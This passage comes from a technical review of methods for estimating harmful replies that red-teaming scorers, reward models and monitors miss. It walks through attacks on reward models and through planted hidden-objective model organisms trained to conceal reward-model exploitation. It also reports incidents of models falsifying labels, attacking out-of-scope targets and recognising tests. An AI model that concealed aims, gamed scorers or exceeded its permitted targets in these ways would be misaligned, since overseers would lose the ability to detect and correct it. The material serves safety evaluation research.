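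The attacks are a better test. The gap ranked a randomly chosen successful attack above a randomly chosen failed one 97% of the time, compared with 82% for the usual measure, the probability of the harmful reply alone. With ten attempts per request, ReMiss succeeded on at least 94% of requests to three lightly guarded models but on only 11% of requests to Llama 2 7B chat. Any reply without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success, so these figures are probably too high.

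On Llama 2, the gap stayed positive for every request even under attack, meaning the model's implicit reward always favored refusing. The few attacks counted as successes were therefore either false alarms or cases where the model complied anyway. Compliance is still possible because the gap measures how training changed the probabilities of the refusing and complying replies, not which reply is now more likely.

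A more basic problem with using ReMiss to find a reward model's mistakes is that its formula assumes training fully succeeded. If the reward model scored the replies to a prompt correctly but the policy didn't learn from those scores, the implicit reward will still be wrong. ReMiss can't distinguish incomplete training from a bad reward model, so a developer would have to score the replies with the actual reward model to find out which caused the error.

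### Disagreement with a second reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, present a method from NVIDIA called Adv-RM, which attacks a reward model directly. The attacker writes replies to ordinary prompts instead of writing prompts for a target. It earns a reward when the reward model under attack, $r_1$, gives a high score and a second reward model, $r_2$, gives a low one:

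$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score of an ordinary model's replies to the prompt. The constant $C$ lowers the reward whenever a reply misses the threshold.

Bukharin and colleagues put both models' scores on the same scale and set $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. With $\lambda = 10$, a reply that scores 1 on $r_1$ and −2 on $r_2$ earns 21, while a reply that scores 1 on both earns −9. The large weight keeps the attacker from producing replies that both models score well but to different degrees. When they weighted the models equally in one experiment, the success rate fell from 93% to 16%.

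The attacks targeted three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's reply above an ordinary one but the evaluator preferred the ordinary reply.

| Reward model under attack | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
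| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

For Llama-Nemotron, the success rate was 83% or 24% depending on who evaluated the replies. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that some of the attacks may have worked on the LLM judges too. When LLMs judged, an attack also counted as a success only if they preferred the same reply regardless of which was shown first. A developer who relied only on Llama 3 would have thought this reward model much more robust than it was.

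The mistakes differed between models. The Skywork model gave high scores to replies that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long replies with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to text without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other.

Disagreement between two reward models is a useful sign of a bad reply only when it is extreme. In a test that used a third reward model's scores as the measure of true quality, disagreement had almost no correlation with the quality of ordinary replies (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among the attacker's replies, where disagreement was much greater. Adv-RM therefore keeps only replies on which the disagreement is unusually large.

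Bukharin and colleagues repair a reward model by adding about 1,000 comparisons in which the attacker's reply loses to an ordinary one, then retraining it from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. That result has the same weakness as the 4.3% for ARES, because Adv-RM misses any bad reply that both reward models overrate. Shared mistakes are especially likely if the two models learned from the same raters or started from the same pretrained model. In the experiment that used a third reward model as the standard, those two models differed only in the random order of their training data.

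The second standard can also come from inside the reward model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a "Hacker" policy to search for high-scoring replies. An "Auditor" network uses the reward model's internal representations of those replies to learn to recognize high scores that don't fit the usual difference between chosen and rejected replies. But if raters consistently chose a harmful kind of reply, the Auditor could miss it because its high scores would fit that pattern.

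### The policy that wrote the reply

REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), uses two policies to label the replies. One is trained on ordinary preference data and generates replies of the preferred kind, while the other is trained on the same data with the labels reversed and generates replies of the rejected kind. REFORM assumes that each reply belongs to the same class as the policy that generated it.

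The reward model then guides the writing towards its own mistakes. At each step, REFORM takes the five tokens that the policy considers most likely. To find a good reply with a low score, it chooses the token $v$ that minimizes

$$r(x, y_{<i}\,v) - \alpha \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far. The first term lowers the reward model's score, and the second keeps the text fluent. To find a bad reply with a high score, REFORM uses the other policy and maximizes the score instead. A result counts as a mistake if a good reply scores below the original rejected reply, or a bad one above the original preferred reply.

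In one example, a refusal with erratic capital letters scored −1.2, while a harmful answer to the same request scored 2.1. REFORM can also find weaknesses that nobody thought to look for. Pathmanathan and Huang report that it exploited a multilingual weakness in reward models based on Qwen but not in those based on Mistral.

In the same example, the reply that the dataset marks as preferred, which scored 3.3, is also harmful. "Preferred" means only that a rater chose it over the alternative, so a policy trained on such data may write harmful replies that REFORM then treats as good. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check whether the replies belonged to the right class, but REFORM doesn't use these checks when it selects replies for training. They suggest adding human labels to that selection step.

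To repair the reward model, Pathmanathan and Huang generated variants of the 5% of comparisons on which it was most confident and correct, added the variants it misjudged to the training data, and retrained it from scratch. To test the repair, they had Llama 3 70B alter preferred replies by padding them, capitalizing or misspelling harmful words, or repeating harmful phrases. According to the conference version of the paper, robustness improved by 35–45% on average. Accuracy on unaltered comparisons fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. When they instead fine-tuned the existing reward model on only the misjudged variants, accuracy on the second dataset dropped to about 52%, close to chance.

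This repair mainly addresses false alarms, where the reward model gives good replies low scores. The robustness test measures whether good replies keep their high scores after superficial changes, not whether bad replies get low ones. REFORM's search was also less complete for bad replies with high scores, the misses that an ordinary search can't detect. REFORM found more of them when it could choose from ten or more tokens at each step, but the text became less readable.

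### Hypotheses checked by an LLM judge

The methods described so far find individual prompts or replies, and a developer still has to work out what they have in common. Wang and colleagues search for general descriptions instead, such as "uses triple spaces between words". A description counts as a bias if adding the described feature raises the reward model's score on average and an LLM judge prefers the version without it more than half the time.

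A language model first reads sampled replies and their scores and suggests features to test. After the rewriting test described earlier, the program keeps the features with the best combinations of results from the reward model and the judge, has a language model write four variations on each, and repeats the process. At the end, three rewriting models from different companies test the remaining features on new prompts, which reduces the risk that side effects of one model's rewriting explain the result.

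The bias towards extra spaces shows how this can work. One of the sampled replies contained a typo, so the first suggestion was that spelling errors raised the reward model's score. Adding them lowered it by 0.40 points, and the next variation, repeated words, lowered it even more. The one after that, extra spacing, raised the score by 0.91 points and led to triple spaces. Five rounds of this process found more than a single round with the same total number of suggestions, although Wang and colleagues ran the comparison only once.

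They also tested whether the search would find biases they had added themselves. They raised the scores of replies with one of three features: an opening such as "Sure", section headings, or lists. They then checked whether the language model suggested the right feature, with ten trials in each condition. It often did, even when random noise was much larger than the added bias, but it did worse when almost all or almost none of the sampled replies had the feature.

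The test covers only the first step, so it doesn't measure how many biases the whole search would find. It suggests that a feature missing from the sampled replies is hard to find unless a later variation happens to produce it. The three features were also easy to describe and had nothing to do with harm. A subtle kind of bad advice would be harder to describe, and the judge would have to recognize it as bad.

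The 17 candidates in the final test came from 7 of the 20 topics that Wang and colleagues searched. A few candidates relate to safety. For example, when a user asked for help with unethical behavior, one candidate was to describe the common mistakes that get people caught. Most of the others concern style or unsupported claims.

### Would a policy write these replies?

A mistake in the reward model harms users only if a policy learns to exploit it. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy may never do so if the exploit requires text very unlike what it normally writes. Under the formula for the best policy, with a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.5$, the 2.52-point advantage for invented details multiplies the odds of such a reply by about 154. If the starting model invents details in 1% of its replies to questions about events that never happened, the trained policy would do so in about 61%.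 Triple spaces had an advantage of 0.41 points when the search first tested them, which makes them only 2.3 times as likely. If the starting model used them once in a million replies, they would still be extremely rare after training.

Bukharin and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained ordinary policies against the three reward models for three times as long as was best for quality. People judged only 18–24% of the resulting replies to be mistakes of the kind Adv-RM searches for, compared with 79–100% of Adv-RM's own replies. Much of what a deliberate attack finds is therefore text that ordinary training seldom reaches.

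Repairing those mistakes still helped, as policies trained against a repaired reward model improved for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell. But the repair did not make the reward model better at recognizing harm. It scored 85.1% on the safety part of RewardBench, compared with 85.4% for a reward model trained the usual way.

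## How can failures that the scorer never flags be counted?

Studies of automated red-teaming commonly check what share of flagged replies are real failures, which gives the scorer's precision. Fewer check how many real failures the scorer missed. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists six measures for judging a red-teaming system. One is a false-positive rate, which experts estimate from a sample, but none measures missed failures.

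Failures that the scorer never flags are hard to count, mainly because reviewers have to read so many replies to find them. If a scorer flags 1,000 replies, reviewers can read all of them and count the real failures. But if only one unflagged reply in 10,000 is a real failure, they have to read about 100,000 unflagged replies to find ten. At 30 seconds each, that takes more than 800 hours.

### Reading a random sample

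A smaller sample can still put an upper limit on the number of misses. If a share $p$ of the unflagged replies are real failures, the chance that $n$ random replies include none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a developer reads 3,000 random unflagged replies and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate among unflagged replies is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of replies read. A single failure in the sample would raise the limit to about 0.16%. Among ten million unflagged replies, a limit of 0.1% still allows 10,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require reading three million replies without finding a failure.

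The result also gives a lower limit on recall. If the scorer caught 15,000 real failures in the same traffic and missed at most 10,000, its recall is at least 60%. If training then cuts the caught failures to 1,000, another sample of 3,000 with no failures shows only that recall is at least 9%.

Large tests can find rare failures that smaller tests may miss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, reports that the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a test by the evaluation company Apollo Research. A test of 1,000 runs would have had an 18% chance of finding no falsified labels.

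The rule of three covers only failures that the reviewers recognize. If they notice 80% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate for 3,000 replies rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. If they never notice a certain kind, such as a persuasive false claim, the sample gives no information about it. The replies also have to be independent. A developer learns less from 100 replies to each of 30 prompts than from one reply to each of 3,000 prompts, because a failure may occur only on certain prompts.

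Finally, the sample has to come from the conditions the developer cares about. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses automated audits of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge found internal evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The post criticizes Anthropic for not estimating how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a low failure rate in these audits doesn't put a reliable limit on the rate in ordinary use.

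### Sampling where misses are more likely

Reviewers can find more failures with the same effort by sampling more heavily where failures are likely. Suppose that 200,000 of ten million unflagged replies are about medication, and that 1% of these are harmful, while almost no other replies are. A random sample of 3,000 would include about 60 replies about medication and would contain no failures more than half the time. If reviewers instead read 1,500 replies about medication and 1,500 others, they should find about 15 failures. They then have to scale up each group separately, which gives an estimate of about 2,000 harmful replies among the 200,000 about medication. If they pooled the groups and scaled up 15 failures in 3,000 replies, they would wrongly estimate 50,000 among the ten million.

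This works only if the developer can guess which topics are risky. Another way to choose replies for review is to look for disagreement between scorers. Suppose a second scorer flags 100,000 of the replies that the first one passed. If reviewers read 1,000 of these and find 50 real failures, the first scorer has missed about 5,000 failures in that group. But if they also read 2,000 of the 9.9 million replies that both scorers passed and find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of almost 15,000 failures there. Reviewing only the disagreements would find none of these, because both scorers missed them.

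*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes sampling a few replies to every prompt, then using the results to rank the prompts that haven't failed yet, so that those most likely to fail get more attempts. If an automatic scorer supplies those first results, however, the ranking will favor prompts similar to those whose failures the scorer already detects.

Another approach is to make a rare failure more common, measure how often it occurs, and estimate the original rate from the result. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) does this with models fine-tuned to avoid particular failures. In one case, the model had to write code that compares two secret values without leaking information through its running time. A sample of 2,000 replies usually contained no failures, and directly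 measuring the failure rates before and after fine-tuning took a few hundred thousand replies.

ALE reverses the change that fine-tuning made. If $p_M$ is the probability the base model gives to the next token and $p_N$ the probability after fine-tuning, the altered model uses

$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_M + \alpha\,(\log p_M - \log p_N) - \log Z$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives the fine-tuned model, $\alpha = 0$ the base model, and positive values go further in the opposite direction from the fine-tuning. If fine-tuning cut the odds of an unsafe token from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, then $\alpha = 1$ raises them to 1 in 10. The researchers label about 1,000 replies from the altered model and use the token probabilities of the failures to estimate how quickly the rate falls as $\alpha$ does. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three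 of the rate from direct measurement.

People could supply those 1,000 labels instead of an automatic scorer. But ALE amplifies failures that fine-tuning suppressed. If a reward model overrates a harmful kind of reply, training on its scores makes that reply more common, and ALE would make it rarer by reversing the training. A developer might find such replies by exaggerating the training instead, but Reichherzer and colleagues did not test this.

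### Planting a flaw: Anthropic's auditing game

If researchers plant a flaw in a model, they know what a search should find and can measure how often it misses. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams who didn't know about this training to find out what was wrong with the model.

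The model was first trained on synthetic documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then trained it to exploit these biases, and further training taught it to conceal its aim.

A reward model with this bias can't flag responses that exploit it, because a search for low scores misses responses that the model overrates. If the reward model scores an ordinary recipe for Caesar salad dressing at 1 and the same recipe with chocolate at 3, adding the chocolate lowers the attacker's reward. The same problem applies to dangerous biases, such as another of the 52 biases, in which reward models penalize advice to see a doctor. A policy could exploit this by leaving out that advice when answering someone who has been vomiting blood.

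Three of the four teams found the hidden aim. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included searching the data, trying unusual prompts and examining the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into more interpretable features. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the aim. Its access was the closest to that of an ordinary automated search, which also sees only prompts and replies.

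Some unusual prompts did elicit information about reward-model biases from the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that this happened in 1.2% of samples when they asked the model to write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when they asked it to continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely.

### The open replication

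Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They used the same synthetic documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. They sampled six replies to each prompt, four under instructions to maximize the reward model's score. An LLM classifier counted the biases each reply exploited, and DPO trained the model towards replies with higher counts. Because this count replaced a trained reward model, the experiment shows what a policy can learn from biased scores but doesn't measure how biased real reward models are.

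The researchers kept five biases out of the DPO data. They then wrote 100 prompts for each of those five and for five of the 46 biases that remained in the data, and had an LLM judge whether the replies exploited the biases. DPO increased exploitation in both groups. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring replies increased it for the five biases in the data and reduced it for the five kept out.

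The increase for the five other biases suggests that the model learned a general tendency to please reward models. But it had read about all five biases in the synthetic documents. When the researchers described new biases in the prompt, the model was only slightly more likely to follow a preference attributed to a reward model than one attributed to, say, an academic reviewer, and the difference may have been due to chance.

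In the last stage, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to resist questioning. They tested it with an automated red-teaming system, in which Claude plans and conducts conversations to get the model to reveal its aim. They ran this system 100 times at each stage of training and counted how often the model mentioned reward-model biases. The system could get the model to confess before the concealment training, but confessions fell almost to zero afterwards, even when the system was told the biases or could write the beginning of the model's reply.

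The model still exploited the biases as much as before, but the red-teaming system searched for confessions, so its count fell. Anyone reading ordinary replies might still have noticed something odd. In one printed conversation, the assistant says that July has 31.0 days, because another supposed bias favors unnecessary decimals.

The model's resistance to the red-teaming system is not surprising, because the same system had produced the conversations for the concealment training. The two kinds of unusual prompt from the original game are a better test, and they also failed almost completely. For the method that had worked 1.2% of the time, this is roughly consistent with the earlier result, since 100 samples at that rate would contain no successes about 30% of the time. But the method that had worked 11.4% of the time would almost never fail 100 times in a row by chance.

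The researchers also found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited several different biases. But they already knew what to look for, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

### A benchmark of planted flaws

A single planted flaw gives little idea of how often a search would find others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as deferring to users who are wrong, inventing citations, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They taught each behavior in two ways, with example conversations or with documents about it, and combined each way with two methods of training the model not to confess it, which produced four models per behavior.

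An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the run counted as a success if an LLM classifier matched any of them to the true answer. The table shows results for some of the tools, averaged over all the models.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
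| Also summaries from Petri, an automated auditing system | 30.9% |
| Also many replies whose openings another model had written | 51.6% |
| Also many user messages written by the target | 53.2% |
| Also many plain texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

The agent missed the behavior in 42% of runs even with the best of these tools, although it knew there was something to find and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. An ordinary red-teaming search has neither advantage. But the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model for its time, so a more capable one might do better.

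The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it. The rate fell to 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training.

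### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Software testers sometimes plant errors to estimate how many real ones remain. If a search finds half of the planted errors and ten real ones, the simplest estimate is that there were 20 real errors, ten of them still hidden. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

The *AuditBench* results show how much the estimate depends on that assumption. Finding ten natural flaws implies a total of about 19 if they are as easy to find as those in the easiest group, and 45 if they are as hard to find as those in the hardest group. These figures are only an illustration, because the benchmark measures how often one agent finds one flaw per model.

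Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, for two reasons. *AuditBench* notes that fine-tuning on a narrow behavior changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal activity, while a natural flaw may be more spread out. In the auditing game, the training data also contained documents explaining the biases, which a developer would not have if the flaw came from raters slightly preferring flattery.

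But the researchers also trained these models to hide their flaws, and most natural failures probably arise without such training. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 was obvious, and some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed something odd before release. Planted flaws are therefore more useful for comparing search methods than for estimating how many natural flaws remain. Even the comparison may not apply to natural flaws, because most of the tools in *AuditBench* did no better than ordinary conversation on models with the strongest concealment training.

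### How developers check their own graders

Developers also use synthetic cases to test the LLM judges that monitor their models. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each continue 54,218 coding tasks taken from internal use by its staff, and a monitor rated the results from 0 to 4 for misaligned behavior. A 4 means the action is part of a broader misaligned plan. So far, the monitor has given a 4 only by mistake or on synthetic test cases. Those cases show that the monitor can recognize some real plans of this kind, if they resemble the synthetic ones.

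The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's results at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. These ratings relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found in separate tests that Astra's reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehavior. The monitor may therefore have missed a larger share of Astra's serious failures, in which case the true drop was smaller than 53%. However, other tests in the system card also suggest that Astra is better behaved.

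Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures in its tests does not establish reliability in other settings. Anthropic similarly lists as a limitation in its *Risk Report* (2026) that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than the company expects. The report also has a section on evaluations of Anthropic's automated offline monitoring.

### Comparing independent searches

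When different people search for failures, each can find some that the others missed. In one test of Astra, OpenAI gave the model very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target that it was not supposed to attack. Astra never attacked that target, while GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a separate test with simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. These results don't conflict with those of the first test, because the situations were different and Astra often considered that the institute's environment might be simulated. But a developer who had seen only the first test would have had no sign of these failures.

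The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that what red-teaming finds depends on who is on the team, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. *AuditBench* gives an example with automated search. The agent found a model's tendency to defer to users in 17 of 64 runs without summaries from Petri, and in 41 with them. For a model that cared unusually strongly about animal welfare, the summaries reduced the number of successful runs from 60 to 37.

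Capture-recapture turns the overlap between searches into an estimate of what both missed. Ecologists developed it to count animals, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a program. If one search finds $n_1$ failures, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists, a common estimate of the total, given in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study that discusses the method's use on citation data, is

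$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1$$

Suppose an automated search finds 40 kinds of failure and a human review finds 30. If 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is about 60, and the lists together contain 50 of them. If only 6 appear on both, the estimate is about 181 and the lists contain 64, so most of the failures have not been found.

The formula is only as good as its assumptions, which red-teaming can easily violate.

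| Assumption | How red-teaming can violate it | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The searches are independent | Both use the same scorer | Too low |
| All failures are equally easy to find | Both searches find the obvious ones | Too low |
| Every listed failure is real | A list contains false alarms | Too high |
| Reviewers match the lists correctly | They treat two different failures as one | Too low |
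| The set of failures stays the same | The developer fixes some between searches | Too high |

The first assumption matters most here. Suppose a model has 200 kinds of failure, of which its reward model can recognize 100. Two searches with this reward model each find 60 of those 100, and 36 are on both lists, the number expected by chance. The simple form of the estimate, $n_1 n_2/m$, gives 100. It leaves out the other 100 kinds, which the reward model can't recognize, and nothing in the lists shows that they exist.

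False alarms can cause an equally large error in the other direction. If one list contains every real failure and only half the entries on the other are real, the same formula gives twice the true number of failures.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on a problem with a known answer: how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from its logs. Two of the logs often lost records at the same time. With those two alone, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of evidence, a record of what the agent had changed by the end, raised this to 269. (Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their data.)

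In simulations, the method could also fail without warning. When the other logs were 20% more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final record, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet it barely widened. Matching records by what the actions did also caused errors. In one setting, the intervals then contained the true number 40% of the time, compared with 95% when every action had an exact identifier. Failures found by red teams have no such identifiers, so reviewers have to decide whether two prompts reveal the same problem.

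Incident reports are more like the different kind of evidence that helped Theodoro, because people who report harm don't use the developer's scorer. But they arrive after the harm has happened and cover only what users notice and object to. The reward model and the incident reports could both miss flattery that users enjoy, which would again make the estimate too low.

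## Do other scorers, panels or rules close the gaps?

Besides measuring how often a scorer errs, developers can try to reduce its errors by changing how replies are judged to be failures. They can write narrower rules, add a second model, or replace the scorer with a program or a person. Some of these changes reduce false alarms, some reduce misses, and several reduce one while increasing the other.

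### A rule for each goal

A harm classifier rewards any reply that looks harmful, whatever the attacker was trying to achieve. Beutel and colleagues instead gave each attack its own goal and a specific criterion for success, such as "explains in detail how to embezzle money" instead of "explains how to commit a crime". An LLM judge then decided, yes or no, whether the reply met that criterion. A language model generated the goals in bulk, either by extending a short list of examples or by rewriting requests from a dataset of human attacks.

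The attacker was about the size of GPT-3.5, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. In the full version of the method, the attacker wrote five attacks in a row for each goal and learned after each one whether it had worked. Its reward was a product of four scores:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{style}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

$R_{\text{example}}$ compares the first attack with an example written for the same goal, which keeps attacks on different goals from becoming alike. $R_{\text{length}}$ lowers the reward for long attacks so that the attacker can't look varied just by adding filler.

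$R_{\text{style}}$ applies from the second attack onwards. Beutel and colleagues added it because the attacker tended to find one template, such as a request for a satirical op-ed, and reuse it for different subjects. They turn each attack into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and remove the part that reflects the goal. They then compare what remains, $\phi$, with the same quantity for earlier attacks. Before rescaling, the score for attack number $T$ is

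$$R_{\text{style}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\, \text{sim}\big(\phi(x_t), \phi(x_T)\big)$$

An attack therefore scores poorly if its style closely matches even one earlier attempt.

The first test used prompt injections with harmless goals, such as getting the target to add a certain link to its reply. A general harm classifier can't recognize this failure, because the same reply would be correct if the user had asked for the link, so each goal's own rule was the only measure of success. An untrained attacker succeeded on 2% of attempts at new goals. Training it to write single attacks raised this to 32%. Training with five attacks per goal raised it to 42%, or 35% when the variety score considered only style.

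The second test looked for unsafe replies. Here $R_{\text{success}}$ was the average of the rule's grade and the score from OpenAI's moderation classifier.

| How the attacker was trained | Success according to the moderation classifier | Success according to the goal's own rule | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation score only | 96% | 0% | 0.05 |
| Moderation score and Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards | 69% | 1% | 0.21 |
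| Rules, single attacks | 89% | 15% | 0.31 |
| Rules, five attacks per goal | 86% | 3% | 0.38 |
| Rules, five attacks per goal, style reward | 79% | 3% | 0.48 |

The full method produced much more varied attacks than training on the moderation score alone, and it lost only part of the success rate. But the attackers largely ignored the rules. Averaging allowed this, since a reply with a moderation score of 0.95 and a rule grade of 0.02 still averages 0.485, while multiplying the two would give 0.019. Beutel and colleagues mention multiplication as an alternative but don't report testing it.

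The moderation classifier supplied half of the reward and also produced the success rates in the second column, so Beutel and colleagues' warning about attackers that exploit the grader applies to their own results. They have seen anecdotal signs that narrower rules reduce this problem, but they consider it unsolved.

In the bank study, the judge's records showed credit given for the wrong goal. A narrow rule can prevent this, but it also misses other harmful responses. If the attacker asks for help with embezzlement and the target responds with a racist insult, the rule about embezzlement gives no reward. The rules also cover only the goals that a person or language model thought of.

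Stricter instructions for a general judge can involve a similar trade-off, though its size varies by dataset. When Gautam and colleagues changed their judges' instructions, precision on the WildGuardMix dataset rose from 64% to 96%, but the share of harmful replies missed rose from 8% to 19%. On JailJudge, precision rose from 89% to 96% and the share missed fell slightly.

### One scorer for the search and another for the evaluation

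An attacker that has learned to exploit one scorer may not fool a different one, but a second scorer exposes only the mistakes it doesn't share with the first. Suppose a search flags 1,000 replies, 400 of them real failures and 600 false alarms. A second scorer recognizes all the real failures and repeats 10% of the false alarms. It confirms 460 replies, and 87% of those are real failures. If it repeats 70% of the false alarms instead, it confirms 820 replies, and only 49% are real failures.

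A second scorer reveals few of the first scorer's misses, because developers often give it only the replies that the search has flagged. Even if it scores every reply, few will contain the harms that the first scorer misses, because the search has moved away from them. To look for those harms, the developer would have to run another search with the second scorer supplying the reward.

The second scorer also needs different training data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, evaluated trained policies with both a large reward model and PaLM 2, a general language model. The large reward model had learned from the same human comparisons as the smaller ones used in training, while PaLM 2 had not seen them. The evaluation with PaLM 2 found more reward hacking, with the policies' win rate falling as they moved further from their starting point. An evaluator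 that learns from the same raters as the training reward model can therefore make a policy look better than it is.

A separate evaluator can also track what happens to a scorer's misses during training. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two small chatbots to lower the probability of harm estimated by Jev, the commercial decision model from the bank study. Qwen3Guard, which was not used in the reward, labeled all 76,800 replies in each run. The researchers counted those it labeled harmful but Jev passed with high confidence.

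The share of harmful prompts that led to a harmful reply Jev passed fell in all 11 runs. In most runs, however, it fell more slowly than the share that led to a harmful reply Jev caught, so Jev passed a growing share of the remaining harmful replies. The earlier example with 10,000 harmful replies illustrated this drop in recall. When the researchers replaced Jev's probability with a yes/no reward, the amount of harm Jev passed rose in both runs.

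Lee and colleagues also used a second reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. When the classifier WildGuard supplied the reward, this judge detected a significant rise in passed harm in one of two runs. They recommend a human audit after any such signal, because a reference judge similar to the reward judge may miss the same harm.

### Two scorers with overlapping misses

Running two scorers on every reply and flagging it if either one does should reduce misses. The size of the reduction depends on how often both miss the same replies. If each scorer misses a share $p$ of the real failures, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then

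$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p\,(1-p)$$

If two scorers each miss a fraction $p = 0.2$ of the failures and their misses are independent, 4% of the failures are missed by both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, that share rises to $0.04 + 0.6 \times 0.16$, or 13.6%. The second scorer then catches only 32% of the failures that the first one misses, instead of 80%.

The same formula applies to false alarms. The next table assumes that each scorer also flags 5% of acceptable replies.

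| When the pair flags a reply | Misses, independent errors | Misses, correlation of 0.6 | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one scorer in use | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Either scorer flags it | 4% | 13.6% | 9.8% | 6.9% |
| Both scorers flag it | 36% | 26.4% | 0.3% | 3.1% |

With two scorers, the developer can reduce either misses or false alarms, but not both. A majority vote among three would reduce misses to 10.4% and false alarms to 0.7% if the scorers' errors were independent. As the correlation between their errors approaches 1, both rates return to those of a single scorer.

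Harm classifiers miss many of the same replies as Jev. On a standard set of 267 harmful replies, Jev confidently passed 30. Lee and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of those 30, and WildGuard missed 16. If their errors were independent, Jev and Llama Guard 3 would have shared about 3 misses. Jev's misses correlate with each classifier's at about 0.45.

Stronger judges did not close the gap. Lee and colleagues tested several LLM judges, including frontier models, on ten replies from late in training that Jev had confidently passed and people had labeled harmful. No judge caught more than one. Ten replies is a small sample. Training against Jev had favored replies that Jev passes, but it had not selected for replies that fool the other judges.

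Some developers save money by using a cheap judge where its confidence is high and sending the remaining replies to a stronger judge. Harmful replies that the cheap judge passes with high confidence never reach the stronger one. Raising Jev's confidence threshold from 0.93 to 0.99 cut these misses from 11.2% of harmful replies to 1.9%, but raised the share of replies sent to the stronger judge from about 19% to 63%.

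### Larger panels

Adding more judges brings quickly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

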